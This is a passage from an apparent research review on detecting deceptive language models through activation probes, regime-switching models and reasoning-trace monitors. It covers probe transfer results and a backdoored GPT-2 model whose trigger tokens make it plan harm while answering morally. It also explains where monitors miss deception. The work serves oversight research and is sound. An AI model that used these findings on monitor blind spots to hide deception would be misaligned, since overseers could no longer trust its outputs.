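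### Whether the change is large enough

Fitting without labels can miss even a clear change if it is rare. In the earlier example with 40 dimensions, adding a fifth regime improved BIC only if it raised the log-likelihood by an average of more than 0.33 per step. If a model deceives in 1 percent of steps, each deceptive step has to add about 33. Shifting the next vector by δ standard deviations adds about δ²/2, so the shift has to be about eight standard deviations.

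A probe can detect deception from a much smaller shift in the activations than a regime-switching model needs. If deception shifts the activations by three standard deviations along one direction, a probe that reads this direction has an AUC of 0.98, yet adding a regime for deception would still worsen the BIC. Sharing one matrix and covariance across all regimes would reduce this problem, because each new regime would then add far fewer parameters.

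### How deception probes transfer

Labels make deception easier to find, but it is unclear how well a probe trained on one kind of deception detects another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them. A standard general-purpose probe averaged 0.689. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best specialized probe for each dataset after seeing the results.

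*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B's replies to prompts that told it to deceive with its replies to prompts that only gave it a reason to. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.893 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.934 for probes trained on spontaneous deception.

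The probe transferred much worse when it also had to identify the type of deception. It correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of omissions when trained on instructed examples. Even probes trained on spontaneous deception were close to chance (0.530) before the reply began, so they were not simply detecting the incentive in the prompt. During the reply, they may have detected the same contradictions in the text that GPT-4.1 mini had used to label it.

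Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for a more general signal in personas. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. As each character, the model answered ten questions about what to disclose. They averaged the activations for each character and applied PCA. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones.

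They then trained probes on only the first three components. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full vectors, with the largest gains where transfer had been worst. Some were less accurate on the dataset they were trained on. The components could therefore be useful inputs to a switching model. But their clean separation does not mean that deception would stand out in ordinary conversations, because about half of the characters were deceptive by design.

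### Models that reason in continuous vectors

Visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers, which makes internal signals more valuable. Continuous-thought models are an extreme case because they feed each reasoning vector back in as the next input instead of writing words. The resulting sequence of vectors is well suited to a switching model.

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a small GPT-2 model to reason about social situations and respond to two special trigger tokens. The first token made the model reason toward harm but still give a moral answer. Adding the second made it give the harmful answer. The share of moral answers fell from 91.7 percent with the first token alone to 12.4 percent with both.

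Ramjee trained a probe to separate runs with both triggers from runs with only the second. Ramjee then tested it on runs with only the first trigger and runs with no trigger. The model's answers were almost equally moral in both. The probe's accuracy fell from 89.4 percent at the first of six reasoning vectors to 58.3 percent at the sixth. Ramjee concludes that the model plans harm early and then suppresses it.

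A simpler explanation is that the probe could have detected the trigger token itself, whose trace might fade over later vectors. In both training and testing, every positive example contained the first trigger and no negative example did. Training the model with several triggers and holding one out of the probe's training data would help separate these explanations.

If the signal does reflect hidden planning, a filter could carry the early evidence forward to the sixth vector, whereas a probe that reads only that vector would miss most of it. A running sum of probe scores could also carry the evidence forward.

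### Labels and matched controls

Most deception datasets use instructions to produce deceptive examples, so a detector may learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception. For example, Natarajan and colleagues trained a general-purpose probe on examples that pair the same factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent, but probes that detected the instruction's effects would show the same pattern. Natarajan and colleagues also note that earlier probes of this kind often flagged fiction and role-play.

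Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They suggest that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, the claim was false but not deceptive.

An analyst can test for such confusions with conversations that resemble deception in all but one respect:

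| Control | What the model does | Faulty detector it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fiction | Writes the same falsehoods in a story the user requested | Responds to falsehood or role-play |
| Sincere error | Gives the same wrong answer without knowing the right one | Responds to falsehood or uncertainty |
| Permitted secrecy | Withholds the same fact but openly says so | Responds to secrecy |
| Resisted temptation | Tells the truth despite the same incentive | Responds to the context |

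For fiction, the model should play both honest and lying characters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the direction separating statements people in a past era believed from statements they rejected was nearly perpendicular to the direction for truth. A truth probe may therefore miss what a character believes.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) compared lying with sincere error by training one GPT-2 model to give wrong answers only after a trigger word and another to always give the same wrong answers. The share of the activations' variation that lay outside their eight main directions was more than twice as high for the triggered lies as for the other model's errors. However, only the lying model's prompts contained the trigger word, and this share tends to rise with the number of tokens. Adding the word to both models' prompts would make the control fairer.

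In agent tasks, the analyst also has to check what the model could have known. *DecepEval* (2026) specifies that a failed test alone does not establish deception, and that evaluators must not assume an agent had evidence it could not see.

Permitted secrecy matters because it shares many signs with deception. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists "confidentiality and secrecy" among the internal features related to deception. One of Mahadik and Skapars's deceptive characters is a gatekeeper who decides what information to pass on, which is also an ordinary part of many jobs.

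The detector has to stay fixed across these controls. Jayabahu tested a truth probe on Llama 3.1 8B under 14 system prompts. Refitting the probe for each prompt gave AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the AUC of a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Refitting a switching model for each control could similarly make a change in the fit look like a change in the language model.

### What an alarm would justify

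An alarm from a deception regime would mean that the activations resemble those from conversations that someone labeled deceptive. That would justify examining the conversation more closely, but it would not establish that the model was deceptive. An investigator could compare the model's claims with the evidence it had, resample the reply, and repeat the question without the incentive to deceive. Varying what the listener already knows would also help, because a model trying to create a false belief should adapt its answer.

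Reading a model's reasoning is useful but can miss deception. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash predict decisions from reasoning traces cut off before the decision appeared. It correctly classified about 97 percent of the traces that ended honestly but only 53 percent of those that ended in deception. With equal numbers of each, about 95 percent of its predictions of deception would be right, but about a third of its predictions of honesty would be wrong.

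Correcting flagged runs automatically is riskier than reviewing them. Li and colleagues steered the activations toward honesty in the 264 test runs that their detector flagged. Of the 216 that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, but of the 48 that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive. When deception is rare, most flagged runs will be honest, so the same correction could cause more deception than it prevents.
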